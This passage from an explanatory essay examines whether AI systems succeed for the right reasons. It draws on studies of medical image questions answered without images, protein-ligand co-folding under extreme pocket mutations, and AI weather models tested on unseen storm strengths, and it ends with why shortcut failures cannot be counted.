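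With general-purpose models that read both text and images, researchers can run a simpler test by removing the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this with leading models on standard sets of medical questions. The models often still chose the right answer, even when the question seemed to depend on the image.

This shows that a high score on such questions is poor evidence that a model can read medical images, though the model may still use an image when it has one. It could answer correctly without the image because the text mentions a patient's age and symptoms, from which a good doctor could also make an informed guess, or because it saw the question during training. If a model scored 80% with the images and 65% without them, only the 15-point difference would be evidence that it had used them. The models in the study date from 2025, so their scores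 are weak evidence about current ones, but the test is easy to run on any model.

### A molecule that stays where it was

Scientific predictors are useful partly because they can be applied to things nobody has measured. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts how a protein fits with a smaller molecule, such as a drug. Several similar programs do the same. They are accurate on many known examples, but a program could get these right either by representing the forces between atoms or by matching the protein to similar ones in its training data and placing the molecule where molecules usually sit in them.

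In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested programs that predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together. They took a protein that holds the molecule ATP in a pocket and changed the pocket's amino acids in the programs' input. In one test, they replaced them all with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the chemical groups that hold ATP in place. In another, they used a bulky amino acid that should leave no room for ATP. The programs still mostly placed ATP in the same pocket, sometimes with overlapping atoms.

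A chemist might use such a program to predict whether a mutation would stop a drug from binding. These results suggest that the program could wrongly predict that the drug still binds. However, the changes were extreme, and a program might handle milder ones correctly. The researchers also judged the predictions by chemical principles, without making the altered proteins.

An earlier version, AlphaFold 2, provides evidence on the other side. It predicts the shape of a protein without other molecules, normally using the sequences of related proteins, which contain strong clues about the shape. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) withheld these sequences and gave it candidate shapes of varying quality. Its confidence was a good guide to which candidates were close to the true shape. The researchers argued that it had learned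 an approximation to the energy that determines how proteins fold. The two findings are compatible, since a network could learn a good deal about how a protein folds and still rely on familiar examples to place other molecules in it.

### Storms stronger than any in training

AI weather models now rival or beat official forecasts of where hurricanes will go. They learn from decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the present one, usually without using equations from physics. This gives them something close to a world model, though it doesn't include actions. We can't tell from their forecasts alone whether it would respond correctly to conditions unlike those in the records.

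In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2024) tested whether a model called Pangu-Weather responds to disturbances in physically realistic ways. They started the model from an average state of the atmosphere, which never occurs on any real day, and then disturbed it. Steady heating over the tropics produced waves that spread much as theory predicts, and a small disturbance over the Atlantic developed into a hurricane. A model that only matched today's weather to similar past days would probably fail these tests.

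In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow quickly and eventually limit how far ahead anyone can forecast, a phenomenon called the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that the same model, Pangu-Weather, did not reproduce this rapid early growth. A forecaster who relied on it would greatly overestimate how far ahead the weather can be predicted.

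In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained the AI weather model FourCastNet without any hurricanes or typhoons of Categories 3 to 5, then tested it on storms of Category 5, the strongest. It underestimated their strength, a dangerous error because people might not evacuate. But when the researchers removed strong storms in only one ocean region from the training data, the model had some success with Category 5 storms there, so it had carried over something it learned from storms elsewhere.

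These results fit the theorems' claim about robust control, since a model that captured all the relevant causes should still work for a stronger storm. They also show that partial knowledge can be enough to predict some outcomes well. A hurricane's path depends mainly on the large-scale winds around it, which resemble those of many past days, so a model can predict a record storm's path well and still underestimate its strength.

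### Why nobody can count the shortcuts

We can't tell from these cases how often systems succeed for the wrong reasons, because researchers can report only the shortcuts they discover. Ten reports could come from 20 faulty systems, if researchers caught half of them, or from 1,000, if they caught one in a hundred. Researchers also rarely write case reports about systems that rely on the right causes. To estimate the rate, they would have to choose systems at random and examine each one equally thoroughly.

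Reviews of the COVID-19 research come closest to this. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* summarises two of them. One found that most published prediction models for the disease were at high risk of bias, and the other that the models for detecting it in chest images were unfit for clinical use because of flawed methods and biases. But these reviewers judge how researchers collected their data and tested their models, so a model with flawless documentation may still rely on chest tubes in the images, while one built on poor data may happen to have learned the right signs.

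Collections of incidents can also include events that may never have happened. The AI Incident Database, which gathers reports of harm and failure, has an entry for the neural network said to have learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks, although one of the reports filed under that entry is an essay arguing that the incident never took place.
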